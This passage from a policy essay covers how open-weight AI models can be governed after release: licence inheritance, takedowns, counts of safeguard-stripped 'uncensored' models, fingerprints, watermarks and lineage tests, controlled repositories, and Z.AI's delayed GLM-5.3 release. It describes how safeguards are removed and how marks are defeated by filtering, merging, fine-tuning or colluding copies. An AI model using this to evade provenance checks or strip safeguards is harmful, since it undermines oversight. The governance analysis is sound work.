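For comparison, the team looked at PyPI, the main collection of Python software packages. They started from packages with a strict "copyleft" licence, which requires derivatives to keep the same terms, and scored how restrictive the licences were further along the dependency chain. The score fell from 1.00 to 0.42 within two steps, then mostly levelled off. A plausible explanation is that packages list the other packages they need in machine-readable form, whereas a model's maker has to choose to restate its parent's terms. The comparison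 is loose, however, because it used a different measure and using a package is not the same as altering a model.

Xu and colleagues then simulated rules that Hugging Face could impose. When models without licence information took on their parents' terms, the horizon didn't move until the site applied the rule to more than half of them. Many such models had no ancestor with clear terms to inherit. Requiring models to declare a licence worked better, moving the horizon to 8.5 steps on average when the rule covered half of the models and to 19.8 when it covered three-quarters. However, the simulation marked a model as restricted when nobody could find any upstream terms, which settles its status for an auditor but doesn't recover what the original developer wanted.

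### Enforcing a licence

If someone uses GLM-5.3 to harm another person, the victim is not a party to Z.AI's licence and normally can't sue under it. Z.AI can sue someone who holds a copy if it can find them, but it has to show that the copy came from its model, and it needs a court with jurisdiction over the defendant.

Its claim could rest on contract or on copyright. The difference matters greatly to later holders, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, while copyright applies to everyone. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced a software licence that came inside the box. It added that the licence would not bind someone who found a copy in the street, although copyright law would still limit what the finder could do with it. A person who gets GLM-5.3 from a stranger's page is in much the same position as the finder.

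Copyright may not protect model weights, though. US copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a machine-made picture. An automatic training process, rather than anyone at Z.AI, set the values of GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights. A developer could answer that its staff chose the data, the architecture and the training goals, and that these choices shaped the weights. The question is unsettled. Copyright more clearly protects the code and documentation that come with the weights, but a later holder can replace those.

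Later holders may also get little notice of the licence terms. People can download GLM-5.3 without clicking to accept anything, and the licence is one file among about 150. People who modify a model can also get the licence wrong. The licence file in a compressed version of Z.AI's earlier GLM-5 at first named DeepSeek as the copyright owner, until linzhao-amd changed it to Zhipu AI, another name for Z.AI, in *Update LICENSE*. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises companies to check the licences of a model's training data as well as the model's own, but training data is declared for only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face.

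Xu and colleagues stress that a legal duty doesn't expire after a certain number of steps, even though people lose the public evidence of it. Licences therefore work best against companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. The think tank CEPA warns American start-ups that adopting a Chinese open-weight model means accepting the contract that comes with it. An anonymous user who has stripped out a model's safeguards has much less to fear from a licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes better documentation and licences, but acknowledges that they need robust enforcement and suitable laws behind them.

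### Recalling copies

There is very strong evidence that nobody can recall copies of open weights after release, but it doesn't establish that nobody can count the copies or hold their owners to account. People who say that nobody can govern released weights often combine these three claims.

A repository may remove a model because of a term in the licence of a project the model builds on. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Its staff cited a clause in the licence of an underlying project and said that people were using the model for political purposes. Hugging Face, which stored the files, chose to apply the upstream restriction to the derivative without any court being involved.

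The removal had no effect on copies elsewhere. Under the main US takedown law, a copyright owner has to identify the material it wants a site to remove, and the uploader can object. A notice about Z.AI's repository would not cover a compressed copy under another name, let alone one on another site or somebody's hard disk. The owner would also have to claim a copyright in the weights that it may not have.

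In 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model on a file-sharing network about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but the weights remained easy to find.

Repositories may also decide to leave a model up. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models, which lack the usual safeguards, on Hugging Face. The site had labeled 16.52% of them "not for all audiences".

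### Counting copies

Public listings can be counted. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, about a quarter more than Xu and colleagues had found four months earlier. Z.AI's model card for *GLM-5.3* listed 37 compressed and three fine-tuned versions in early September, within weeks of its release. Model families can grow much larger, and Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of one IBM model over five generations.

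The most detailed count of models without safeguards is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Its researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some with Chinese and Japanese equivalents, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. A language model sorted the 17,727 results and linked 12,360 repositories to the removal of safeguards:

| Type of repository | Number |
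|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |

Compressed copies outnumber the originals by more than two to one, so deleting an original would often leave a version that is easier to run. The total is close to the 11,598 reported in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, but the two searches used different methods, so comparing their totals gives little evidence about growth. Both searches could miss a model whose maker doesn't advertise what it is.

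Neither listings nor downloads show how many copies exist, however. noze recorded 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 on 2 September, and Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* gave 442,064 a few days later. *The ATOM Report* (2026) explains why such figures can't be converted into a number of holders. Automated tests and bots download the same model repeatedly, while a company can download it once and run it on thousands of machines, and some people get it from other sites such as ModelScope. The report still finds that downloads follow the same trends as other usage data, so they are a fair guide to which models are popular.

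### Holding people to account

Accountability doesn't require a complete count of copies. The select agent programme puts duties on the laboratories that register, and the law punishes anyone caught with a vial who hasn't registered, even though the programme has no list of unregistered vials.

Many holders of weights are as easy to find as a laboratory. Repositories and commercial hosts have names and bank accounts. People often work with uncensored models openly, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that use or recommend one. Someone who runs a very large model privately usually has to buy or rent the hardware from a company that knows its customers. People who run smaller models on their own machines are the ones who can stay hidden.

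A government could go further and make it an offence to hold certain weights without registering, as it does with pathogens. For a model that is already public, this would criminalise many researchers and hobbyists, most of whom have done nothing harmful. Enforcement would also require officials who can identify the model on a seized disk, which may have been compressed and merged several times.

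## Recognising a model and its derivatives

An official who seizes a disk or finds an unfamiliar chatbot first has to identify the model involved, to know whether a licence condition, ban or registration duty for a particular model applies. A name is not enough to identify a model, because anyone can rename a file and a host can call its service anything.

The simplest check is a file hash, a short code calculated from every byte of a file. Identical files have identical hashes, so a repository can use hashes to catch exact copies of a model it has taken down. But changing a single byte produces a completely different hash. The hashes of the compressed versions of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face don't match those of Z.AI's own files, although the models are nearly the same. Calculating a hash also requires the file, so a customer can't use this check on a hosted model.

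Other tests still work after some changes to the model. A developer can train the model to give set replies to secret prompts, or modify the weights so that the model's text carries a statistical mark. A tester who has the weights of two models can also compare them directly.

### Secret prompts

A planted fingerprint is a set of secret prompts, each paired with a reply that the model would otherwise rarely give. The developer trains the model on these pairs before release. To check a suspicious service later, the developer sends it the prompts and counts the expected replies, without needing the service's files.

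In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), an early study of the method, researchers trained 11 models to answer ten planted prompts with the Japanese word for hedgehog. The prompts contained random-looking strings of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens. The researchers then trained the models further on ordinary instructions and conversations. One variant, which needs the suspect model's weights, still recovered every reply. The variants that need only prompts recovered fewer than half of the replies in ten of the 11 models. After the researchers rewrote the prompts as dialogues and changed the training, a prompt-only variant recovered all the replies in 11 of 12 tests and 75% in the other.

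A host can easily spot and block strings like these. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore used natural English prompts with plausible but uncommon replies. They planted 24,576 of these prompt-reply pairs as fingerprints in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, with little loss of general ability. In a version with 8,192 fingerprints, more than 60% survived further training. A host that learns a prompt can filter it out, so each prompt may work only once and a developer needs a large stock.

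Making fingerprints more durable can reduce a model's general performance. With 1,024 fingerprints, one training recipe preserved 97% of them and another preserved 77%, but the first model scored 58.0 on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 61.1 for the second.

Fingerprints vary in how well they survive compression. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints remained effective after compression and that most models kept them after further training. *SIF* (2026) tested fingerprints in a model that handles both images and text. The match rate was 0.89 after compression to eight bits per weight, but only 0.49 at four bits.

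### How often chance produces a match

Suppose a tester sends ten secret prompts and treats eight or more expected replies as a match. If an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each expected reply, the probability of exactly eight matches is 45 × 0.01^8 × 0.99^2, where 45 is the number of ways to choose which eight prompts match. Adding the much smaller probabilities of nine and ten matches gives about 4.4 in 10^15. The 1% is a reasonable guess because Nasery and colleagues found that their expected replies had an average probability of 1.4% before they were planted.

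Screening a million unrelated models instead of one multiplies the expected number of false matches by a million, to about 4.4 billionths. The tester could screen every public model on Hugging Face and still expect no false matches.

This calculation assumes that one chance match doesn't make another more likely. The hedgehog fingerprint could easily violate this assumption because all ten prompts share a reply. A model that happened to answer any gibberish with that word would match all ten. If one unrelated model in 100,000 did this, screening a million unrelated models would produce about ten false matches.

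Nasery and colleagues make the matches independent by choosing each reply separately and at random from a few candidates. If there are *k* candidates and the choice stays secret, an unrelated model has at most a 1/*k* chance of matching each reply, however it behaves. They used three candidates, so the guaranteed limit is one in three, much weaker than 1%. For ten matches out of ten, their formula gives a maximum false-match probability of exp(−2 × 10 × (2/3)²), or about 1 in 7,000, which would allow up to about 140 false matches in a million models. With 100 matches out of 100, the limit falls below 1 in 10^38, which is another reason to plant many prompts.

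Further training also weakens the evidence, because a tester who expects some replies to have disappeared has to accept fewer matches. If three matches out of ten were enough, there would be about 114 false matches per million models under the 1% assumption.

### Watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices. In a common design, a secret key determines which tokens are favoured at each step, and the model picks them slightly more often than it otherwise would. A detector with the key checks whether a text contains more favoured tokens than expected by chance. The tester needs a sample of text but no access to the suspect model, though some detectors also need the developer's original model.

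A company that hosts a model can add the watermark as the model writes. People who run their own copy can turn this off, so the developer of an open-weight model has to build the watermark into the weights. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested several ways of doing this on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the share of watermarked texts that the detector caught for two of these methods, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts.

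| Change to the model | Watermark taught by further training | GaussMark, which adds noise to some weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to four bits (NF4 format) | 98% | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| 500 steps of full training on web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of full training on web text | 22% | 29% |

Compression preserves the watermark because compressing a model is meant to leave its behaviour almost unchanged. Merging the model with others or training it further weakens the watermark, even when nobody is trying to remove it.

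Newer designs do better in some respects. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) add a watermark by changing only the model's final layer. Their detector caught nearly all watermarked text with 1% false positives, and compression made no real difference. After they trained the model to follow instructions, the detector still caught all of its news-style text but only 70% of its answers to instructions, which are most of what a chatbot writes. Longer training on web text weakened every watermark they tested.

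The 1% figure may not hold for other kinds of text either. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that the typical score of an unmarked text depends on its source, so the method has no single false-positive rate that a tester could quote in court. The developer must also keep the unmarked weights private, so the method can't protect a model that is already public.

*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that simulates a merge at every training step, so that the model learns a watermark that would survive one. For one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Further training the watermarked models on a subject such as mathematics still reduced detection on that subject from about 98% to between 15% and 25%.

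The loss of quality from marking a model can be small. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports 92% detection with 1% false positives, and a loss of at most 0.43 percentage points on any of four benchmarks. Bakshi and colleagues found no statistically clear loss on three benchmarks. But a stronger mark generally reduces quality more. *MarkTune* (2025) describes this trade-off for GaussMark and tries to improve it.

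### Comparing two sets of weights

A lineage test compares the weights of two models to find out whether they are related. The tester needs both sets of weights, but the developer doesn't have to add anything to the model before release.

Measuring how far apart two models' weights are isn't enough to tell whether one is derived from the other. By the measure in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than the unrelated model Amber was.

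*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a better way to test whether two models share an origin. The order of a model's hidden units (small components inside each layer) depends on the random numbers from which training starts, and fine-tuning normally leaves that order unchanged. The test pairs up the most similar units in the two models and checks whether they occupy the same positions. If the models started separately, every ordering is equally likely, so the tester can calculate how often chance would produce such a close alignment.

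Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same design. The test identified all 69 related pairs, and for each one the probability of such a result arising by chance was too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the related models was Llemma, which had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

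People can disguise a model's weights without changing its answers, which defeats this version of the test. A second version resists many such disguises and can compare models of different designs. Its results looked like chance on the 141 unrelated pairs and were close to zero for every related pair, although it doesn't give exact probabilities. It still worked after the team retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also locate the shared parts, such as the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta used to make a smaller model. That could help with a model assembled from several sources.

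Other weight comparisons are less reliable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports tests in which two of them gave clearly lower similarity scores for some heavily fine-tuned models, while scores from the paper's own method stayed near the maximum.

Lineage tests don't detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model can acquire much of the original's capability without inheriting any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues count such models as independent, and *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) also labels them unrelated in its benchmarks. Planted fingerprints probably don't carry over either, since the training answers are unlikely to include replies to the secret prompts. Watermarks are more likely to carry over, because one way to install a watermark is to train a model on another model's watermarked text. Regulators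 would need other evidence, such as training records, to apply a rule to distilled models.

### Services without a planted mark

A developer can't add a fingerprint to copies that people have already downloaded. If a host also keeps its model files private, a tester has to identify the model from features that occur naturally in its answers.

*Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs detailed access to the original model but only text replies from the suspect service. It assumes the host doesn't try to detect the test prompts or alter its answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test for less cooperative hosts, in which the tester uses prompts that look like normal traffic and compares the service's answers with those of a reference copy. A dishonest host can still make detection harder by sending some requests to a different model.

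*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tried to recognise model families from the number of tokens that services counted in each prompt. The method was perfect on the examples used to develop it, but in the final test on held-back examples it could assess only half of the cases, and it recognised half of the related pairs among those. Matching token counts can show that two services process text in the same way, but this doesn't prove that their models are related.

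A tester can also narrow a list of candidate base models to a shortlist. The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) excludes candidates that look unrelated to the model being tested, and limits the probability of excluding a true ancestor. The shortlist may still contain unrelated models, so investigators could use it to decide where to look but not to justify a penalty.

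### Hosts, incidents and leaks

None of these marks is permanent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says people can get around them with some effort, but compares them to fingerprints, which help criminal investigations even though some criminals wear gloves. It says the main obstacle to adoption is likely to be building the tests into the platforms that distribute models.

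The easiest use of secret prompts is to find hosts that have failed to register. A regulator could get the prompts from the developer, send them to public services, and ask any service whose answers match the model's for its files or records. A false match would take up some of an innocent host's time. Missed hosts are the bigger weakness, because a company can filter the prompts or serve only customers it trusts. A lack of matches is therefore poor evidence that a host is complying.

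When investigators try to attribute an incident to a base model, a lineage test on a seized model file can provide very strong evidence, but a few messages may provide almost none. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a body of text reflects the order of a base model's training data. Given enough text, the test still worked after further training equal to 30% of the original amount, but it was infeasible for short items such as social media posts.

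Identifying the base model also doesn't establish who modified or ran it. Anyone who downloads a watermarked model can produce text with its watermark, so harmful text with Z.AI's watermark wouldn't show that Z.AI had written it. Developers might make false claims about other people's models. A trusted third party could reduce that risk by recording the secret prompts and replies before release.

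Proving who leaked a model requires a different mark in each recipient's copy. If every recipient gets the same file, even a perfect test can only show that the leaked model is the one they all received. Per-recipient marks are impractical for a model that anyone can download anonymously, but a controlled repository could make them a condition of access.

Recipients can defeat simple marks by working together. If every copy has its own fingerprint, a group can compare their copies' replies and suppress the ones that differ. *BlackCATT* (2026), a study of models that several parties train together, also found that simple marks were not enough when recipients combined their copies.

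Nasery and colleagues give each fingerprint to a random selection of copies, so that any small group of copies is likely to have some in common. In a simulation with 2,048 copies, they could almost always identify at least one member of a group of three once each copy had about 500 fingerprints. Any three copies would share about 29 of these, which the group could not find by comparing the copies' replies. The number of fingerprints needed rises steeply with the size of the group. The team did not test groups that also train the model further, which a determined leaker might well do.

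A match shows whose copy leaked, but someone may have stolen it from the recipient. Investigators would still need access logs or other evidence to establish who took it.

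## Releasing weights through controlled repositories

A controlled repository gives weights, or supervised use of them, only to approved people and organisations that have accepted its conditions. Tse and colleagues list it as an option for models in their yellow zone, which are too risky for an ordinary public release.

### From application to suspension

Suppose a university laboratory wants to study how well a new model finds software flaws. A repository with full controls would handle the request in eight steps:

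1. The head of the laboratory applies for the model and lists everyone who will use it.
2. The repository checks their identities and asks the university to confirm that it employs them.
3. The applicant describes the planned research, and a reviewer decides whether it needs the weights at all. Many projects need only hosted access.
4. The university signs an agreement that sets security rules and bans passing the weights on. Its signature matters more than the researcher's, because a university can't easily disappear.
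5. The repository delivers the files, perhaps encrypted and with a fingerprint unique to this recipient, or opens an account on its own computers.
6. Whoever runs those computers logs who uses the model, when and for what.
7. An auditor compares the logs with the stated purpose and inspects the security.
8. If the laboratory breaks the agreement, the repository suspends its access and orders it to delete its copies.

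The last three steps are weak when the files are stored on the laboratory's own machines, because the laboratory then keeps the logs itself and nobody can prove that it has deleted every copy.

### Where the copies end up

| Design | Who holds the weights | What the repository can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved download | Every approved user | Audit, refuse later versions, take legal action | One leak can make the model public |
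| Supervised use | The repository | Monitor, limit or stop any project | It needs expensive hardware, and users depend on the repository |
| Temporary control before public release | The developer, and perhaps a few testers | Everything, until the release date | All control over copies ends on that date |

Supervised use can allow much more than chatting with the model. A researcher could fine-tune the model, change individual weights and study its internal calculations, all on the repository's machines, and take away only results that pass a check. Those results might include an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only with the original model.

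A large model's size makes it slow to copy out of a repository. A user who could take out one gigabyte a day would need more than four years to copy Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of files, though a more heavily compressed version would take less time.

For a hospital that can't send patient records off its premises, supervised use is no substitute for a download.

### Gated downloads and known leaks

Hugging Face already lets developers "gate" a model. Users have to log in, share their username and email address, and answer any questions the developer has added. The developer can approve each request individually or let the site approve them automatically. Automatic approval produces a list of names that nobody has checked, so it does little to control who gets the model. Meta gated its Llama 2 models on the site, but other users posted ungated copies, which the licence allowed.

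Google DeepMind set stricter terms in 2024 for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. It published the code but gave the weights only to academic applicants, for non-commercial use, and banned them from sharing the weights. These terms protect a commercial asset as well as the public, so they are weak evidence of how dangerous Google thought the model was. EvolutionaryScale published the smallest version of its protein model ESM3 and offered larger versions only through hosted access. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, has argued for managed access to biological AI tools, with stricter checks for those that could do more harm.

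Requiring approval for downloads failed most famously in 2023, when Meta's first Llama model leaked. About a week later, a volunteer had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

Other models have leaked since. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted the model Miqu-70B on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. An identity check on the customer would not have prevented that leak. In July 2024, files for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B circulated online about a day before the official release.

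### The genomic data precedent

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has run dbGaP, a controlled repository for genomic data, for nearly two decades. Applicants must be senior staff, such as tenure-track professors, and an official at their institution must co-sign the request. A committee of government employees checks that the proposed research fits what the people who gave the data agreed to. Approval lasts a year. Researchers may not try to identify anyone in the data or share it with people outside the request, and they must report a security breach within 24 hours. Since January 2025, institutions have also had to attest that their computers meet a federal standard for protecting sensitive information.

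Researchers have still violated these rules. In 2009 a Yale researcher published an analysis before the data's embargo ended, and the journal retracted the paper. Later, a professor at Cleveland State University used genomic data in work on race and intelligence. NIH found that he had broken the terms of access and suspended him from the system, and the university dismissed him.

Both cases were discovered because of a published paper. Someone who uses a model to write malware won't publish the result under their own name, so a model repository could rely much less on publications to reveal misuse. Its penalties might also deter fewer people, because a start-up that loses access to one model can switch to another, whereas academic geneticists depend on NIH for data and often for funding.

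NIH also uses supervised access. Researchers in its All of Us programme analyse participants' records on a cloud platform and may not download them. Supervised access is probably the better template for a dangerous model, since it doesn't depend on the security of hundreds of separate institutions.

### The chance of a leak

Suppose *n* organisations hold a copy, and each has a probability *q* of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them leaks it is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

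If each of 500 holders has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 39% in one year and 78% over three. With 100 holders and a 1% chance each, it is 63% in one year. Keeping the overall yearly risk below 5% with 500 holders would require each holder's yearly risk to be about one in 10,000.

The values of *q* here are guesses, and real holders differ. If 99 careful holders each have a risk of 0.1%, the chance of a leak is about 9%. Adding one careless holder with a risk of 20% raises it to 28%. A repository can therefore reduce the risk more by turning away one careless applicant than by slightly improving everyone else's security. Leaks may also not be independent, because one attacker might break into several holders that use the same flawed software. For the same average *q*, the formula would then somewhat overstate the chance of a leak.

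Supervised use reduces *n*, the number of places from which the weights can leak. A repository with two data centres has only two such places, however many researchers it serves. If each has a 1% chance of a leak per year, the total yearly risk is about 2%. The data centres would attract skilled attackers, but even at 5% each the total is just under 10%. A dishonest user could still misuse the model during a session or train another model on its answers, but the repository could close that user's account, and the weights would not have escaped.

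Temporary control limits the time in which a leak can happen. If eight testers held the weights for two weeks, and each had a 1% yearly risk of leaking them, the chance of a leak would be about 0.3%.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks of control

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, a further-trained version of GLM-5.2, on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended.

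GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. That is slightly above Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 but well below the 78.0% of Mythos 5.

Customers could use the hosted model through Z.AI's API or a coding subscription that started at $18 a month. Z.AI limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users, under what KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* calls a "trusted access" programme. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with a GLM model at their maintainers' request.

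ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names eight outside groups that tested GLM-5.3 with Z.AI: Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security companies or laboratories, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. The trials found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* credits the discoveries to Z.AI's GLM models in general.

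eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.AI published its list of these vulnerabilities on the day it announced the model. The best-known test result therefore predates the two-week delay. It showed what the model could do for defenders but not how well its safeguards would hold. Z.AI promised to run safety evaluations and strengthen the safeguards during the delay. Its model card describes capability tests in detail but reports no tests of the safeguards.

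The weights came out on 25 August according to noze, or on 28 August according to the German site KIberblick, so the delay lasted 11 or 14 days. Several outside assessments followed:

- CAISI published its assessment on 17 September.
- Fasano and colleagues published theirs on 29 September. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that in their tests GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview managed 56.
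- The security firm Irregular reported in October that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes this as the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

By then nobody could act on the results by withholding the weights.

A short delay before releasing weights can leave enough time for an outside test. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as not yet released, so the two institutes seem to have finished at least a first assessment in those 11 days. They found that Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the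 most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20.

Z.AI's two-week delay could give software maintainers a little time to fix the reported flaws and security partners some time to prepare. But it is short compared with the lag of four to seven months in AISI's July tests, or the five months trusted defenders had with Mythos Preview. Many users take longer than two weeks to install a fix.

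The delay also could not make the safeguards last. Vonk estimates that removing them costs about $1,200. Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later published its risk framework with Z.AI, told Reuters that this was the first time he knew of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights. OpenAI had delayed its own open-weight model for safety reasons in 2025, as *Beyond the Binary* recounts. Z.AI's delay is a useful precedent, but the company announced a release date before finishing its evaluations, and a delay works as a safety check only if a bad result can extend it.

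### Access in stages and tiers

In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines Lab published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which proposes releasing a model in stages with no fixed end date. Trusted defenders would first use the model through an API to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it into security tools, while vetted safety researchers would get "white-box" access to its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before the company decided whether to publish the weights. Each stage would require evidence from the one before, and the company might never publish the weights.

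Hosted fine-tuning is the most distinctive stage. Thinking Machines argues that it keeps most of the benefits of openness because customers can use their own data and training methods, but acknowledges that it makes more serious misuse possible than an ordinary API does. The company runs a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage. A university that needs to work offline might reasonably disagree that hosted fine-tuning keeps most of the benefits.

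The company had recently published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, and the company made versions of both models that complied with harmful requests. It found no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier. But it hasn't yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next or what would stop a release, so it's unclear whether the path would restrain anyone.

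Toh and Jain take the decision away from developers. Their model, MAIAM, has three tiers:

- AI for Learning covers deliberately limited models, which anyone could download anonymously.
- AI for Exploration covers stronger models for research and business. The most capable of these could require registration, identity checks and gated downloads.
- Full-Scale Frontier AI covers the most capable models. Vetted organisations could use them under supervision, but nobody could download them publicly.

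An evaluator would score a model's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The model would go in the highest tier that any score indicates, so a developer couldn't get a frontier model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. This rule is cautious, but one doubtful score could restrict an otherwise harmless model.

MAIAM would put GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 in the top tier if it counts them as near the frontier, but people have already downloaded both, and a tier system can control only future releases. The think tank CFG, which also wrote *Beyond the Binary*, similarly suggests in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes.

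### Who runs the repository and who gets in

A developer knows its own model best and can start quickly, but it might refuse competitors or critics. A government agency has more authority, but some researchers would not want it to see their work. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, with an international body to publish common criteria. They compare the international body to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. But the task force's standards are voluntary, and a body like it couldn't make anyone refuse a download. National institutes also have different priorities. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Britain's has concentrated on frontier safety, while Singapore's seems more interested in particular applications.

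NIH's rule that applicants must be senior staff would work badly for cybersecurity, where many people who find serious flaws work alone or for small firms. A repository could accept a record of responsibly reported vulnerabilities instead of a university post. It would still have to refuse some applicants, and a mistaken refusal could end a research project. Applicants would need a deadline for the decision, written reasons for it, and a review by someone who was not the original decision-maker. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) also asks governments to consider how to help people who lose access.

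Foreign researchers are the hardest group to treat fairly. In 2019 a US government inspector criticised NIH for not considering the risks of giving foreign investigators access to genomic data. Since April 2025 NIH has barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran and three other countries from its controlled data. A model repository with the same rule would exclude many good researchers because of where they work. Selection can also favour one country without a formal ban. All eight outside groups named in the GLM-5.3 trials are Chinese, although the flaws they found are in software used worldwide.

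Under approved download, users pay for their own hardware. According to KIberblick, running GLM-5.3 takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Under supervised use, the repository pays for the hardware, as well as for reviewers, security staff and auditors. If the repository subsidises supervised use, more people could have access. Gomes cites a finding that only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the processors that AI models need. Researchers elsewhere could use a model they couldn't run themselves, but the owner of the foreign machine it runs on could cut them off.

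### Whether restriction moves the risk out of sight

Gomes mainly objects that people who lose access to open weights may turn to unapproved tools and foreign suppliers, where oversight is weaker. As evidence, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, and a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools.

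These examples show that people evade controls, but neither involved a controlled repository. The smugglers moved hardware, and the employees used public AI services against company rules. Gomes also distinguishes restriction without an alternative from restriction combined with monitored, subsidised access, which he expects would keep more activity where auditors can see it. A well-run repository would be an example of the second kind. His objection applies more strongly to a repository that takes six months to answer an application.

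Kembery and colleagues point out that open release also hides risk, because governments know less about who uses a downloadable model and how. Even if a repository loses some applicants to unmonitored tools, it still has records of the rest, and public downloads produce no comparable records.

A delay can also help even if people eventually get an equivalent model elsewhere. Defenders with early access can fix flaws before most attackers have the same tool, and some careless or impatient people will give up if they have to apply. Determined attackers are more likely to look for another source. Restricting access therefore works better against casual misuse than against a well-funded group, unless the restricted model is clearly better than anything available without an application.

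That advantage lasts only until an equally capable model becomes freely downloadable. Legitimate users then have little reason to apply for the controlled model, and attackers have no reason to steal it. The repository could review its conditions whenever this happens and drop those that now only inconvenience researchers.

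## Encrypted weights and keys held in hardware

A hospital that has to keep patient records on its premises can't use a model on a repository's computers, and the repository may not trust the hospital with a copy of the weights. Encryption can let the hospital run the model on its own servers without being able to read the weights.

The weight files are easy to encrypt, but running the model requires the actual values of the weights, as Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single pass through a model with about 100 million parameters takes several minutes, and Kimi K3 is 28,000 times larger than that model.

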